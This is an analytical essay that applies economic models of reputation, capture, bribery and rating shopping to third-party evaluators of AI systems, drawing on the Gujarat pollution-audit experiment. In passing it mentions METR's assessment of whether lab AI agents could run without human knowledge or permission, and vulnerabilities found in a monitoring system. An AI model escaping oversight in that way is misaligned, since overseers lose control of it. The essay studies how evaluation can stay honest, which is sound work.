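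In a modified version of the running example, a competent evaluator finds 90% of defects if it works but only 30% if it coasts, the same as an incompetent one. If clients expect competent evaluators to work, a reputation of 50% rises to 75% after a find and drops to 12.5% after a miss, so the evaluator has a strong incentive to work. At 99.9%, a miss lowers its reputation by less than one percentage point, so it can safely coast.

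Clients can also work out that an evaluator with a reputation of 99.9% will coast, so they won't pay extra for that reputation. An evaluator slightly below that level then gains nothing by improving its reputation, so it coasts as well, and the same reasoning applies to the evaluator below it. If firms' types never change, competent firms make no effort even at the beginning, at least in equilibria where effort depends only on reputation and nobody chooses at random.

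Effort can survive if clients have a continuing reason for doubt. Suppose that each term there is a 5% chance that new people take over the evaluator without clients noticing, and that half of such newcomers are competent. However many defects the evaluator finds in a row, its reputation never passes about 96%, and from there a miss brings it down to 77%. If effort is not too burdensome, there is now an equilibrium in which competent evaluators always work. Competent evaluators thus benefit in one respect from clients' continuing doubt, because clients reward them for showing that they are still competent.

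But the doubt must not be total, because if new people took over every term, clients could learn nothing about the current team from the record, and nobody would work to improve it. Even with moderate turnover, there is a second equilibrium in which no evaluator makes an effort. If clients expect no effort from anyone, they pay all evaluators the same, so no evaluator has a reason to be better than clients expect.

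How much of this applies to AI evaluation depends on how well a competent evaluator performs when it makes little effort. In the original running example, such an evaluator still finds 80% of defects, while an incompetent one finds 30%. Clients would pay for that difference even if they expected no effort, so a good reputation keeps its value and newcomers work to earn one, as in Holmström's model. If tests went out of date so quickly that a competent evaluator reusing last year's tests was hardly better than an incompetent one, Mailath and Samuelson's model would fit better and the whole structure would be more fragile.

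Clients should also watch who owns a respected name. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, new firms can buy the names of old ones. As Wolitzky summarises the result, competent newcomers buy middling reputations and build them up, while inept ones buy either poor reputations or very good ones, which they then run down. If a highly regarded evaluator is sold, clients have reason to examine its next few reports closely.

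### Why reputations built on noisy results fade

An evaluator might instead want a reputation for diligence or honesty as such. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, ask whether an opportunist can keep up such a reputation forever. One of their examples, with an evaluator and a series of clients as the players, has these payoffs (the evaluator's first):

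| | Client relies on the verdict | Client stays cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator works | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Evaluator coasts | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The evaluator always gets 1 more by coasting than by working, and the client should rely on the verdict only if the evaluator is at least 50% likely to have worked. If they met once, the evaluator would coast, the client would be cautious, and each would get 1. Now suppose clients think a few evaluators are conscientious and always work. Earlier work by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine shows that a sufficiently patient opportunist can exploit this belief to earn an average of almost 2 per term, measured from the start.

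Cripps and colleagues prove that the reputation behind these earnings eventually disappears. The intuition is that if clients were sure the opportunist works, its results would look just like a conscientious evaluator's. Clients would then learn nothing from them, so a bad result wouldn't hurt the opportunist's reputation, and it would have no reason to work. The opportunist must therefore coast at least some of the time, which makes its results slightly worse on average, and over a long enough record clients find out what it is.

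This depends on results being noisy. If clients could see every lapse, a single one would expose an opportunistic evaluator, so it might never lapse. When results are noisy, one lapse does almost no harm to its reputation once clients have made up their minds, but accumulated lapses reveal that it is opportunistic.

Clients can take a very long time to detect occasional coasting. In the original running example, a competent evaluator that coasts in one case out of ten finds 89% of defects instead of 90%. Each case provides on average only 0.00054 nats of evidence against it, so clients who started at even odds would need about 8,500 cases to reach odds of 99 to 1 that it sometimes coasts. At 30 evaluations a year, that would take more than 280 years, even if clients learned the truth about every case.

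For AI evaluators, the theorem matters more as a warning about what reputation cannot detect than as a forecast of collapse. An evaluator that occasionally cuts corners could keep its good name for longer than anyone is likely to need its services. Cripps and colleagues defend the long view for other reasons, namely that an analyst often doesn't know how old a relationship is and that a social planner should care about later clients as well as early ones. They suggest that models of lasting reputation need something that keeps renewing uncertainty about types, such as changing talent in Holmström's model or turnover in Mailath and Samuelson's.

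### Breakthroughs and disasters

Much of an evaluator's work takes longer than a term to pay off. It has to hire biologists, build testing software and learn how a new kind of model behaves. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2010), in *Reputation for Quality*, study this kind of investment. A firm's quality is either high or low, and only the firm knows which. At random moments its quality is drawn afresh, and the draw is high if the firm happens to be investing at that moment. Reputation is the probability that clients assign to the quality being high. The firm invests when

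rate of new draws × value of having high quality > cost of investing

The value of having high quality depends on how clients learn about it.

In one case, customers learn about a firm's quality through breakthroughs, which only a high-quality firm can produce. A breakthrough raises the firm's reputation to 100%, a gain of 70 percentage points for a firm at 30% but only 5 for a firm at 95%. Firms therefore invest when their reputation is below some cut-off and stop when it is above. After a breakthrough, a firm doesn't invest again until its reputation has gradually fallen below the cut-off.

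If clients learn through disasters, which only low-quality firms suffer, the pattern reverses. A disaster sends a firm's reputation to zero, so the firm at 95% invests because it has a lot to lose, while a firm with a poor reputation has too little to lose to invest. Reputations end up at one extreme or the other. A firm that has had a disaster stays at the bottom, since clients no longer expect it to invest and so would not credit it if it did. For some values, there are many possible cut-offs for the reputation above which firms invest, and which one applies depends on what clients expect.

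In the model, a published discovery is a breakthrough. When METR reported new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring system, readers could be fairly confident that METR's staff were competent. A false pass that comes to light is a disaster. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had one in the Enron scandal and then lost its audit business. Neither case fits the model perfectly, because weak teams sometimes find defects by luck and strong teams sometimes miss them.

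Confidentiality therefore affects which evaluators invest in their skills. If developers quietly fix what evaluators find and forbid them to publish it, most of the news that reaches clients will be about failures. New evaluators would then have little reason to invest, because clients would rarely hear of their successes. Permission to publish discoveries would help new evaluators more than famous ones, who keep investing mainly because they fear a visible failure.

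That fear may be weak. If 2% of missed defects ever come to light, a competent evaluator that works instead of coasting reduces its risk of a visible failure from 0.4% to 0.2% per evaluation. Effort costs 0.6 in the running example, so working is worthwhile only if a visible failure would cost the evaluator at least 300, or thirty terms' income from a certificate worth 10 per term.

### When an honest verdict looks like capture

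Reputation can do worse than stop working. In Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003), an honest expert's wish to look good destroys all the value the expert could have provided. The expert is a mechanic who can tell whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up. Dishonest mechanics always replace the engine. Customers see a mechanic's past repairs but never learn which were necessary. An honest mechanic who has had to replace several engines in a row therefore starts to look dishonest, and has a reason to give the next car a tune-up even if it needs an engine.

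A "safe" verdict from an AI evaluator raises suspicion because a captured evaluator calls every system safe. Suppose hospitals take turns deciding whether to buy an AI system, and each can hire an evaluator to judge the system it is considering. Half of the systems are safe. An honest evaluator can tell which ones are safe and wants what its clients want, so both gain 1 from a correct verdict and lose 2 from a wrong one. A hospital that hires nobody gets 0. Each hospital can see the evaluator's earlier verdicts but not whether they were right.

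Clients initially think there is a 10% chance that the evaluator is captured. If an honest evaluator always tells the truth, it says "safe" half the time, while a captured one always says it, so each "safe" verdict should double the odds clients assign to the evaluator being captured.

| "Safe" verdicts in a row | Probability that the evaluator is captured |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
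| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 78% |

An honest evaluator is worth 1 to a client. A captured one is right half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. Clients will hire an evaluator as long as the probability that it is captured is at most two thirds. They will still hire it after four "safe" verdicts in a row, but would stop for good after a fifth.

Suppose the evaluator has given four safe ratings, and the next system is safe too. If it says so, it gains 1 now and nothing afterwards. If it issues a false warning, it loses 2 now but proves that it isn't captured, because a captured evaluator never warns. Clients will then hire it in every later term. With a discount factor of 0.9, those terms are worth 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 today, so a false warning is worth 7 in total, compared with 1 for the truth. A false warning is worth more than the truth whenever the discount factor is above (1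 + 2) / (2 + 2), or 0.75.

Clients foresee that after four "safe" verdicts even an honest evaluator will warn, whatever it finds. Such a warning is right only half the time, so it is also worth −0.5 to them, and nobody hires the evaluator after the fourth. Since a fourth "safe" verdict would end its work, an honest evaluator would issue a false warning after the third. Clients foresee that too, and the same reasoning continues back to the first client, who doesn't hire either. As a result, the nine in ten evaluators who are honest and competent get no work.

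Wolitzky proves the result for evaluators who choose at random as well, and shows that it still holds if bad experts act strategically. The proof assumes that clients always hire an expert who has proved honest. Without that assumption, clients may sometimes hire other experts, but the benefit to clients and honest experts shrinks to nothing as experts become more patient. Patience makes the false warning more tempting here, although it normally makes reputation work better.

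If most systems were safe, a single "safe" verdict would be much weaker evidence of capture. If nine in ten were safe, it would raise the odds of capture by only a ninth instead of doubling them. But an honest evaluator would also have fewer chances to show that it isn't captured by issuing a genuine warning.

### When the bad-reputation result fails

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify the conditions that produce this collapse. Clients must be free not to hire the expert, and later clients must learn nothing new about the expert when earlier ones don't hire. Anything the expert could do to make clients want to hire must also have some chance of looking like bad behaviour.

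Better evidence about outcomes may not solve the problem. Ely and colleagues let later customers see whether each repaired car ran, and the result still holds as long as this evidence is imperfect, for example because an honest mechanic can misdiagnose a car. Hospitals that heard about some accidents still could not tell an unlucky honest evaluator from a captured one.

Clients do return if they think the evaluator is likely enough to be incorruptible, meaning it would tell the truth even if that ended its career. With the numbers above, a probability of more than one third is sufficient, because clients then gain from hiring no matter how the other evaluators behave. A small number of incorruptible evaluators doesn't help much. When both incorruptible and captured evaluators are rare, clients return only if the incorruptible ones are far more common than the captured ones.

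An honest expert may also be able to buy credibility. In one variation of the model, the mechanic can give customers money along with the repair. If the sum is large enough for customers to profit even from a mechanic who always does tune-ups (0.5 with the numbers above), the collapse is no longer inevitable, because a single gift can prove that the mechanic isn't the bad type. An evaluator could similarly waive a fee. However, the gift is proof only because the model assumes that the bad mechanic never gives money away, and a captured evaluator backed by a rich developer could easily afford to.

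Openness looks more promising. Ely and colleagues prove that the conditions for their result never hold if hiring the expert reveals its whole strategy, including what it would have done in other circumstances. An evaluator can approximate this by publishing its tests and logs, so readers can check whether "safe" follows from the evidence. An honest evaluator would then have no reason to give a false warning, though it would need the developer's permission to publish.

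Punishing false warnings can also work. Ely and colleagues give an example in which the expert fears something worse than losing clients, and the behaviour that would clear its name risks causing it. A certifier could create a similar fear by planting systems it knows are sound and penalising false alarms about them, which separate clients cannot do.

Limiting what clients remember is a poor solution. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, an article in *Economic Inquiry*, first considers clients who see only recent verdicts. It reports that a long memory still leads to collapse, partly because one client's refusal to hire leads later ones to refuse as well. A short memory prevents the collapse only by making reputation useless. In the hospital example, clients who remembered just four verdicts would never see enough of them to turn away any evaluator, whether honest or captured.

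Ely and Välimäki show that the loss is avoidable when clients also take a long view. A hospital chain or an insurer that expects to need an evaluator for years has reason to keep it on after a suspicious run of verdicts, because it will benefit later from what it learns. In their model, though, the honest expert wants what the client wants. In *Reputation in relational contracting* (2022), the agent wants only to prolong the relationship, while the principal wants successes and few failures. A long-term client of an evaluator whose main aim is to keep the contract would be in the principal's position.

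Nobody has observed a market for AI evaluation collapsing in this way, and developers may be losing the freedom not to hire an evaluator. The six signatories of the September 2026 accord can still drop a particular evaluator, but they can't do without one. Requiring developers to hire an evaluator keeps evaluators in business but doesn't remove the temptation to issue a false warning.

### The pull towards the expected answer

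An evaluator that fears looking incompetent faces the opposite temptation. Wolitzky describes a model of financial advisers by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990), in which smart advisers receive more accurate information than others. If everyone already believes that one asset is a much better buy, an adviser who recommends it looks smarter, so not all advisers can be expected to report their findings honestly.

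Suppose that 90% of AI systems are safe, and that a competent evaluator reads a system correctly 90% of the time and an incompetent one 50% of the time. If both report what they see, the competent evaluator reports danger in 18% of cases and the incompetent one in 50%. Unless clients later learn the truth, a report of danger cuts the odds that the evaluator is competent to about a third of what they were. A competent evaluator with a worrying but uncertain result therefore has a reason to keep quiet.

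The direction of the error depends on what clients suspect. An honest evaluator gains by warning too often if clients mainly worry about capture, while it gains by agreeing with everyone else if they mainly worry about competence. It can escape both pressures when it can demonstrate a finding, since clients then don't have to judge the finding by the evaluator's reputation.

All these models assume that clients want the truth, but drivers taking California's vehicle emission inspections want their cars to pass. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that these drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Firms' failure rates also affected demand among drivers in general. Reputation therefore gave inspectors a strong incentive to be lenient.

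## When the evaluated company chooses and pays the evaluator

Like those drivers, AI developers often want a favourable verdict and decide whether the evaluator gets more work. An evaluator therefore builds its reputation both with governments, insurers and the public, who want accurate verdicts, and with developers, who may prefer lenient ones when they have a launch date to meet.

The two audiences sometimes want the same thing. A developer confident in its system gains from hiring a strict evaluator, because other people will believe the result. The problem is developers that have something to hide or don't want to find out whether their system has flaws.

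### Payment and access in 2026

In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts. Her account is second-hand and the evaluators are unnamed, so it shows that some evaluators feel pressure but not that any has softened a verdict.

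Evaluators have responded to this pressure in opposite ways. METR takes no payment from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations. It can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, which is stricter than its earlier policy. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

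Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, because it thinks evaluation should become an established industry. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a good result, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

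Accenture has a contract with Anthropic for evaluation work. NPR found that it also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. The two firms' press releases about the evaluation did not mention this potential conflict of interest.

| Evaluator | Payment from developers | What a developer could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Access to unreleased models, free computing |
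| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees that don't depend on the result | Future contracts, access |
| Accenture | Fees from Anthropic | The contract, access, other joint business |

Refusing fees removes only part of the pressure, as METR's account of its work shows. In early 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw without public notice until they had approved the use of their confidential information, and they could have that information removed.

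METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies influenced this design and some smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Few evaluators have been so open about such compromises, and it would be unreasonable to trust METR less than a rival that made the same compromises and didn't disclose them.

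Developers have most of the power in these negotiations. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Evaluators' personal ties to AI company staff are a further complication. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, pointed out that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. A certifier that excluded everyone with such ties might have few competent evaluators left.

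### When honesty pays

An evaluator that cares only about its future income will be honest if a lenient verdict would cost it more, on average, than an honest one. The following example uses invented numbers to show when leniency costs more.

Suppose an evaluator makes a total profit of 1 per year and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its profits from next year onwards are worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 today, or 10 including this year's profit. The evaluator finds a serious defect, and the developer wants a pass anyway.

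If the evaluator passes the system despite the defect, there is a 10% chance that the public finds out and the evaluator loses all its business from next year on. The expected loss is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. If it reports the defect, the developer immediately cancels the contract and never returns, so the evaluator loses that client's share of the 10.

| Number of equal clients | Cost of an honest verdict | Expected cost of a lenient verdict | Better for the evaluator |
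|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Leniency |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.9 | About equal |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Honesty |

The evaluator with five clients gives way, and the one with twenty does not. In general, an evaluator with n equal clients will be honest if

1/n ≤ chance of exposure × discount factor

Here the right-hand side is 0.09, so honesty pays if no client supplies more than 9% of the evaluator's profit.

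This condition does not depend on the level of profit, because higher profits raise the cost of losing a client and the cost of a ruined reputation in the same proportion. Patience makes little difference for the same reason. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 only lowers the break-even point from about eleven clients to about ten.

The chance of exposure matters far more.

| Chance that leniency is exposed | Equal clients needed for honesty |
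|---|---|
| 2% | 56 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 6 |
| 50% | 3 |

If 2% of missed defects come to light, as in the running example, an evaluator would need 56 clients, but only six companies signed the September 2026 accord. For an evaluator that worked equally for all six, the chance of exposure would have to be at least 19%, and few evaluators work for all of them.

A developer may not leave after an unwelcome verdict, so the example may overstate what the evaluator loses by giving one. If the developer left only 45% of the time, the evaluator with five clients would break even. But the example may also overstate the loss from an exposed false pass, because it assumes that exposure destroys the evaluator's whole business. If clients treated the false pass as an honest mistake and only half of them left, the evaluator would need 23 clients instead of 12.

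An evaluator that takes no fees faces a similar choice if its work depends on access. Suppose it works with four companies, as METR did in its assessment, values access to each equally, and would permanently lose access to any company whose defect it reported. For self-interest alone to keep it honest, the chance of being exposed for hiding the defect would have to be at least 28%. Many people who work at non-profits would report the defect anyway because they care about the truth. But if the chance of exposure is below 28%, a certifier is relying on such people, and it can't easily tell who they are.

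### High fees and other sources of income

A developer might offer a one-off favour instead of threatening to leave. Levine, Weinschelbaum and Zurita (2025), in *Corrupt Voting*, give a condition for when a corrupt politician refuses a bribe, and it applies equally well to an evaluator. The largest bribe that the politician refuses is

κ × δ/(1 − δ) × (r₀ − r₁) × V

where κ is the chance that others find out, δ is the discount factor, r₀ is the chance of staying in office if nothing comes out, r₁ is the chance of staying after exposure, and V is the average value of a term in office. With a 10% chance of exposure, a discount factor of 0.9, certain renewal without exposure, certain dismissal after it and a yearly profit of 1, the result is again 0.9. The evaluator refuses any favour worth less than 0.9 of a year's profit.

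Higher profits make a difference here, though they don't when a developer threatens to leave. Suppose a false pass is worth $1 million to a developer. The evaluator then needs a yearly profit of about $1.1 million to refuse to give one, which is roughly $222,000 per client with five clients but only $56,000 with twenty.

Roland Strausz's 2005 article *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* models a certifier that resists bribes to protect its future profits. He found that the price needed to keep it honest can be even higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge. Honest certification also has economies of scale, because a certifier with many clients risks more when it takes a bribe from one of them. The market therefore tends towards a single certifier.

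Competition among AI evaluators would lower fees and split the clients among more firms, which would make each firm easier to bribe. This is awkward for governments that hope to create a competitive market. But a single dominant evaluator would have other faults. If it were incompetent, there would be nobody to compare it with, and a certifier could hardly threaten to remove it.

An evaluator can also become harder to influence by earning money from other sources. *Rating the Raters*, a 2009 article by Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet, models this for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. In the model, reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products dominate its income, an opportunistic agency is sometimes too lax. This can lead to a cycle in which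 the agency gains trust by being strict, exploits that trust and loses it when the products fail.

Suppose the evaluator in the five-client example also worked for governments that wanted the truth and would stop hiring it after a scandal. If governments supplied 60% of its profit, each developer would supply only 8%. Losing one developer would cost the evaluator 0.8, slightly less than the 0.9 that leniency would cost, so it would be honest.

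A large consulting firm may be a safer choice than a small specialist because it has more to lose from a scandal, but it may also have other business with the developer. Accenture's other income makes it less dependent on evaluation fees, though some of that income comes from its relationship with Anthropic. A certifier should therefore consider everything the developer could take away, not just the evaluation contract.

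### Shopping for verdicts

A developer can get a misleading verdict even if every evaluator is honest, by hiring several and publishing only the most favourable report.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, a 2009 article by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, models credit ratings when the seller of an asset chooses which ones to publish. Each agency in the model gives an unbiased estimate of the asset's quality. If the asset is simple, the agencies mostly agree, so the seller gains little by shopping around. If it is complex, their estimates differ, and the published ones are too favourable on average because the seller chose them. More competition among agencies increases this bias by giving the seller more ratings to choose from.

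AI systems are complex in this sense. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes gave the same model very different scores, and a developer that could choose between them would choose the more favorable one.

In the running example, a competent evaluator that does the work misses the defect 10% of the time. Suppose a developer hires three such evaluators, whose mistakes are independent.

| What the developer publishes | Chance that the public sees only a pass |
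|---|---|
| One report, from a single evaluator | 10% |
| The most favourable of three reports | 27% |
| All three reports | 0.1% |

Hiring more evaluators greatly improves safety if the developer must publish every report, but reduces it if the developer can choose which reports to publish. If a developer with a defective system hired three evaluators from the general pool of newcomers, each of which independently finds the defect 60% of the time, it would get at least one pass 78% of the time.

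*The Credit Ratings Game*, a 2012 article by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models rating agencies that can inflate a rating to win business but risk their reputation if the product fails. Sellers can choose to buy only favorable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition between agencies can then make the market less efficient because it makes it easier for sellers to shop for a good rating. Agencies inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely. Bolton and his co-authors recommend that sellers pay before they see the rating and that agencies disclose every rating they produce.

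A rule requiring payment in advance would stop a developer from withholding a fee over one unfavorable report. The developer could still choose another evaluator for its next model, so the rule needs to be combined with disclosure.

The right to withdraw quietly can have the same effect as shopping for a favorable evaluator. The terms of METR's pilot allowed a company that disliked how its assessment was going to leave without readers knowing. All four companies named in the report stayed. But if silent withdrawal became normal, published assessments would come mostly from companies that were happy with the results. A certifier could prevent this by requiring evaluators to register each evaluation before it starts.

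### A private reputation for leniency

Developers usually learn that an evaluator is lenient before anyone else does. They know more about their own systems than outsiders do, and they may see drafts and raw results. If the final report is more favorable than the evidence supports, the developer notices at once, while the public may not find out for years.

Sivan Frenkel analysed this situation in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015). In his model, a rating agency wants a public reputation for being credible and a private one among sellers for being lenient, which he calls a double reputation. The private reputation has little value when there are many sellers who each come once, but when a few sellers return repeatedly, the agency may inflate ratings to show them that it will be lenient in future.

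An evaluator might soften its first report for a developer simply to be invited back, without any bribe, threat or request. Frenkel's model predicts this kind of problem in markets like frontier AI, where there are very few developers and they release new models often.

The model also shows why an evaluator's public record, the usual measure of its reputation, could mislead a certifier. Two evaluators might have the same record because none of their false passes has come to light, even though developers know that one is strict and the other lenient. If developers with doubtful systems keep choosing the same evaluator, their choice may be better evidence of leniency than its record. But they could have an innocent reason, such as the evaluator's expertise in a particular risk, so the certifier should treat the pattern as a reason to look more closely.

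### Why the threat of replacement may not deter capture

To counter these pressures, a certifier can threaten to remove any evaluator it catches giving a false pass. Levine and colleagues show that this threat can fail completely if nothing binds the certifier to carry it out.

In the model, an honest politician always refuses bribes and a corrupt one takes them when it pays. The voters learn which kind of politician is in office. Each term, the politician can take a bribe of random size, and if he or she does, the voters find out with a fixed probability. They then decide whether to replace the politician, and replacement is costly for them.

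When voters already know that a politician is corrupt, catching the politician taking a bribe tells them nothing new about how the politician will behave in the next term. They replace corrupt politicians if doing so is easy enough and keep them otherwise, whether or not they were caught. A corrupt politician therefore gains nothing by refusing a bribe and takes every one, except in special cases where voters are exactly indifferent between keeping and replacing the politician.

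The replacement cost that voters will tolerate depends heavily on how many new politicians are honest. In one example, a fifth of them are honest and the average bribe costs the voters 0.5. Voters then replace a politician they know to be corrupt only if replacement costs them less than about 0.4. If all new politicians were corrupt, voters would not accept even the smallest cost.

The result changes if voters can commit to dismissing a corrupt politician who is caught and keeping one who is not. The politician then refuses small bribes so that he is still in office when a large one is offered. The model's formula gives the following results for a discount factor of 0.9 and bribes equally likely to be any size up to a maximum.

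| Chance that a bribe is exposed | Share of bribes refused |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 63% |

Even guaranteed exposure doesn't stop the largest bribes, partly because future bribes are all a corrupt politician gains from office in this model. An evaluator that also earned good fees would have more to lose and would refuse more bribes.

Better monitoring can leave voters worse off if they have committed to dismissing everyone who is caught. Beyond a certain point, the harm from more frequent replacements outweighs the benefit of fewer bribes. Voters can avoid this by forgiving some offences at random, much like the lottery that worked best for a proven evaluator in the running example. In AI evaluation, where a replacement may be hard to find, a certifier could avoid excessive replacements by using fines or a temporary ban on new clients.

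The pessimistic result without commitment depends on the voters knowing who is corrupt. A certifier normally does not know whether an evaluator is captured. It would therefore learn something from evidence of a falsified report, and would want to remove the evaluator even if it had not promised to, as in Banks and Sundaram's model.

Commitment therefore matters most when everyone in the field already knows which evaluators are lenient, but the certifier keeps them because it has no good alternative. The remedy suggested by the model is a rule that leaves the certifier no choice. Levine and colleagues give the example of a constitution that bars anyone convicted of corruption from high office. Similarly, a law could end an evaluator's certificate automatically if an independent panel found that the evaluator had falsified a report.

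### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the measurements to the state's pollution regulator.

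*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system was largely corrupt, even though it already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluators. The regulator had to re-certify each audit team every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

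Low audit prices were an early sign that many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. Plants that paid for an audit reported an average price of about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

Duflo and colleagues then worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants in two regions that appeared to need an audit. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

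- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

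Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reports with reality in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but according to the back-checks, 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the reported values lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

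The new system reduced these false passes by 80%, to about 5% of readings, but it did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported airborne particle levels just under the limit at 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, as the change in air pollution was small and could have been chance. It also came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above it. The size of the average effect depends partly on a few old-system plants with extremely high readings, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

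More accurate audits thus led to cleaner plants, but only where the regulator was willing to act on bad results. An accurate AI evaluation would likewise do little good if nobody could delay the release of a dangerous model.

### The same auditors behaved differently

In the first year, 9 of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system.

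This comparison suggests that much of the false reporting came from the auditors' situation rather than their character. If a certifier had refused to re-certify the worst firms but kept the same payment system, their replacements would have had the same reasons to lie. Screening works best on traits that an evaluator carries from one client to the next, so it is less effective against capture, which depends partly on the client.

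The honesty condition helps explain why the old safeguards failed. An audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. With 15 equal clients and a discount factor of 0.9, about a 7% chance of exposure would be enough to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty. But the regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so the chance was probably close to zero. Re-certification every two years can do little to deter dishonesty if nobody checks auditors' work between renewals.

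Under the new system, plants could no longer dismiss an auditor over an honest report, and back-checks made a dishonest report much more likely to be discovered.

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new system got all the parts together. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that some parts would have achieved little alone. Without checks, auditors might have pocketed the higher pay. Back-checks alone would have left auditors with a reason to please the plants that could rehire them. Random assignment would not have helped if the fee had still been too low to pay for the measurements.

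Some indirect evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy had an effect of its own. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, though something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that the risk of a back-check mattered. Auditors who had recently had one of their plants back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system.

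### Accurate auditors who survived

Some auditors were fairly accurate even under the old system. This is surprising, since most plants seemed to want low readings and could easily have hired a different auditor.

In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared 17 audit firms that plants had chosen themselves. Fifteen reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, though the difference was statistically significant for only seven. The worst firm's readings were about 1.5 standard deviations too low, while the best showed no bias.

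The accurate firms may have survived because clean plants wanted to impress the regulator. Plants that hired a firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy received 22% fewer costly penalties than plants that hired one at the 25th. The more accurate firms also seemed to earn about 12% more per audit, but with only 17 firms this difference could easily be due to chance.

An evaluator's reputation for accuracy can therefore benefit even the companies that pay it. An AI developer with a sound safety case might similarly choose a strict evaluator to persuade a regulator or an insurer. But in Gujarat, dirtier plants could still hire lenient auditors, so the strict firms served only a small part of the market and the overall quality of audits remained very low.

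The head of the regulator told the researchers that there were good and bad auditors and that the regulator knew which were which. Yet audit firms that seriously under-reported pollution were still working in 2010. This is close to the situation in Levine and colleagues' model, in which the principal knows who is corrupt and the threat of dismissal deters nobody.

### What happened afterwards

The regulator adopted several of the reforms. It now assigns auditors at random, and their fees are set in advance, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* by 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development policy and helped pay for this one. A 3ie summary says that the regulator formally approved the changes in 2012 and that the revised scheme dates from January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, a research network that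 includes Duflo and her co-authors, adds that software began assigning auditors across the state in March 2015, so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice.

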